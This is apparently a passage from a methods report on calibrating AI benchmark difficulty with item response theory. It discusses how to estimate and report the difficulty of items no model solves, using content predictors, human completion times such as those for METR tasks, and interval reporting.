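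However, a rating is only a hypothesis about difficulty until success rates confirm it. If models succeed less often at level 3 than at level 2, the rubric works over that range. If nobody solves anything at levels 4 and 5, the results can't show whether level 5 is harder than level 4, or by how much. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that their ratings helped predict behaviour on new tasks, but they were measuring tendencies such as risk aversion and deliberately used easy questions so that ability would not limit the results.

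An evaluator can test the approach by training the predictor only on easier items, using it to predict the difficulty of the hardest items that some models solve, and comparing those predictions with the difficulties estimated from the models' responses. The usual random split between training and test items does not test whether the predictor works on items harder than those it was trained on, because both parts contain hard items. If the training data include items that no model solved, with difficulties that came from a prior, the predictor will partly learn to reproduce the prior.

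Content-based predictions may be more useful for finding broken items. Krsteski and Meyer suggest checking tasks that are much harder for agents than predicted from the description. Their predictor rated one SWE-bench Verified task as average in difficulty, but agents solved it only 9% of the time, and an OpenAI audit had already found that its description left out necessary information. The same audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 tasks that models often failed. With a predictor this weak, many surprisingly hard tasks will be sound, so a large gap is a reason to inspect a task rather than delete it.

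### Human difficulty

People can solve some items that no panel model can, so their completion times might indicate how hard those items are. Liu and colleagues fitted a 2PL to several benchmarks and compared the estimated difficulties with human completion times for 170 METR tasks. The logarithm of completion time explained 81% of the variance in difficulty, and each extra unit of difficulty was associated with a 2.26-fold increase in time. They fitted this line to predict time from difficulty. An analyst who wants to predict difficulty from time should instead regress difficulty on log time, which makes a task that takes ten times as long about 2.3 units harder. Inverting the published line would give 2.8 units.

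The fit is close in large part because the tasks take anywhere from seconds to many hours. By the range-restriction formula given earlier, the same relationship would explain only about 32% of the variance among tasks whose log times are a third as spread out. A set of only very hard items could easily be that narrow.

Other comparisons are less favourable. On Cybench, a set of computer security challenges, the times that Liu and colleagues predicted from difficulty explained 45% of the variance in actual times, although 92% of the predictions were within a factor of two. They had dropped the challenges that no model solved because the difficulty estimates were unreliable, so this result does not cover all-fail items. Krsteski and Meyer found a rank correlation of 0.42 between difficulty and human time for the tasks in their collection that had recorded times.

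Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve instead of a straight line to the relationship between human completion time and difficulty for AI models on METR's tasks. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily elsewhere, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller step for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The available tasks go up to about 30 hours, and they see no reason to assume that longer ones would follow the same pattern. They also cite work that found only a weak link between human time and AI success on video understanding and on a broad range of economically useful tasks.

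METR's task times are uncertain. It typically had about four attempts per task and averaged the times of the successful ones. For 29% of the tasks, it used an expert's estimate because it had no usable measurement. In some of these cases, too few people had succeeded. Expert success rates are also limited, because an item that every expert fails gives only a lower bound on its difficulty. People and models also make different mistakes. On Chen and colleagues' reading questions, the share of models choosing a given wrong option had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with the share of students choosing it.

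Human time is still a better starting point than the same prior for every unsolved item. Nguyen and Fithian's second statistical model centres each task's prior on the difficulty expected for its human time, and sets the prior's width by how much tasks of that length vary in difficulty. A 20-hour task and a 1-hour task therefore get different estimates even if every model fails both. The panel's results can move both estimates, but the longer task's estimate depends almost entirely on the fitted curve.

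### Reporting what the panel could not measure

These substitutes leave considerable uncertainty, which a plain list of difficulties doesn't show. For an item that every panel model fails, the evaluator should publish a lower bound on difficulty instead of a point estimate, along with the assumed discrimination. The table shows example entries for a panel of 100 models at ability 0 and a discrimination of 1.

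| Models that solve the item | Reported difficulty | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.4 (0.0 to 0.8) | None |
| 2 | 3.9 (2.6 to 6.0) | Above the panel |
| 0 | At least 3.5 | Never solved |

If an adaptive test or a scoring program needs a single number for the last item, the evaluator can supply one in a separate column and name the prior or predictor that produced it.

*CWE-bench* (2026) tested eleven agents on 250 security tasks, with four attempts per agent at each task. A Rasch model placed 66 of the tasks above the strongest agent's ability, with a 95% interval of 48 to 78. The interval comes from refitting the model to resampled data, so it does not include uncertainty about the shape of the Rasch curve. Resampling also cannot show how uncertain the difficulty estimate is for a task that no agent ever solved, because every new sample contains only failures. The paper's chart uses hollow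 circles to mark these tasks and those that every agent always solved.

New models' scores also need wider intervals to account for calibration error. The evaluator can draw several hundred plausible sets of item parameters, either from a Bayesian posterior or by refitting to resampled panels, and score the new model with each set. Adding the variance of those scores to their average squared standard error gives the total variance. Each draw must include the parameters for all items together, because drawing them separately for each item would let shared errors cancel.

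Repeating the calculation under several priors, as recommended earlier, widens the interval further. For the newcomer scored under two priors in the earlier example, the interval would cover at least the range from 2.9 to 5.9, making it about twice as wide as with either prior alone.

Anyone publishing a calibration should also state the range of abilities for which it is valid. For the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Sharma and colleagues found that the test is most informative at an ability of −0.35 and much less informative above 0, where the strongest models in their panel are. Publishing the test's information curve would warn users not to read much into small gaps between top models, though the curve, like the usual standard error, ignores calibration error.

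A stricter rule would set the upper limit where items with few or no solvers begin to provide most of the information about a model's ability. The new model in the example would be above that limit. For such a model, the evaluator can report how many of the hard items it solved, which ones, and how other models did on them. Those results remain usable when a later panel changes the difficulty estimates.
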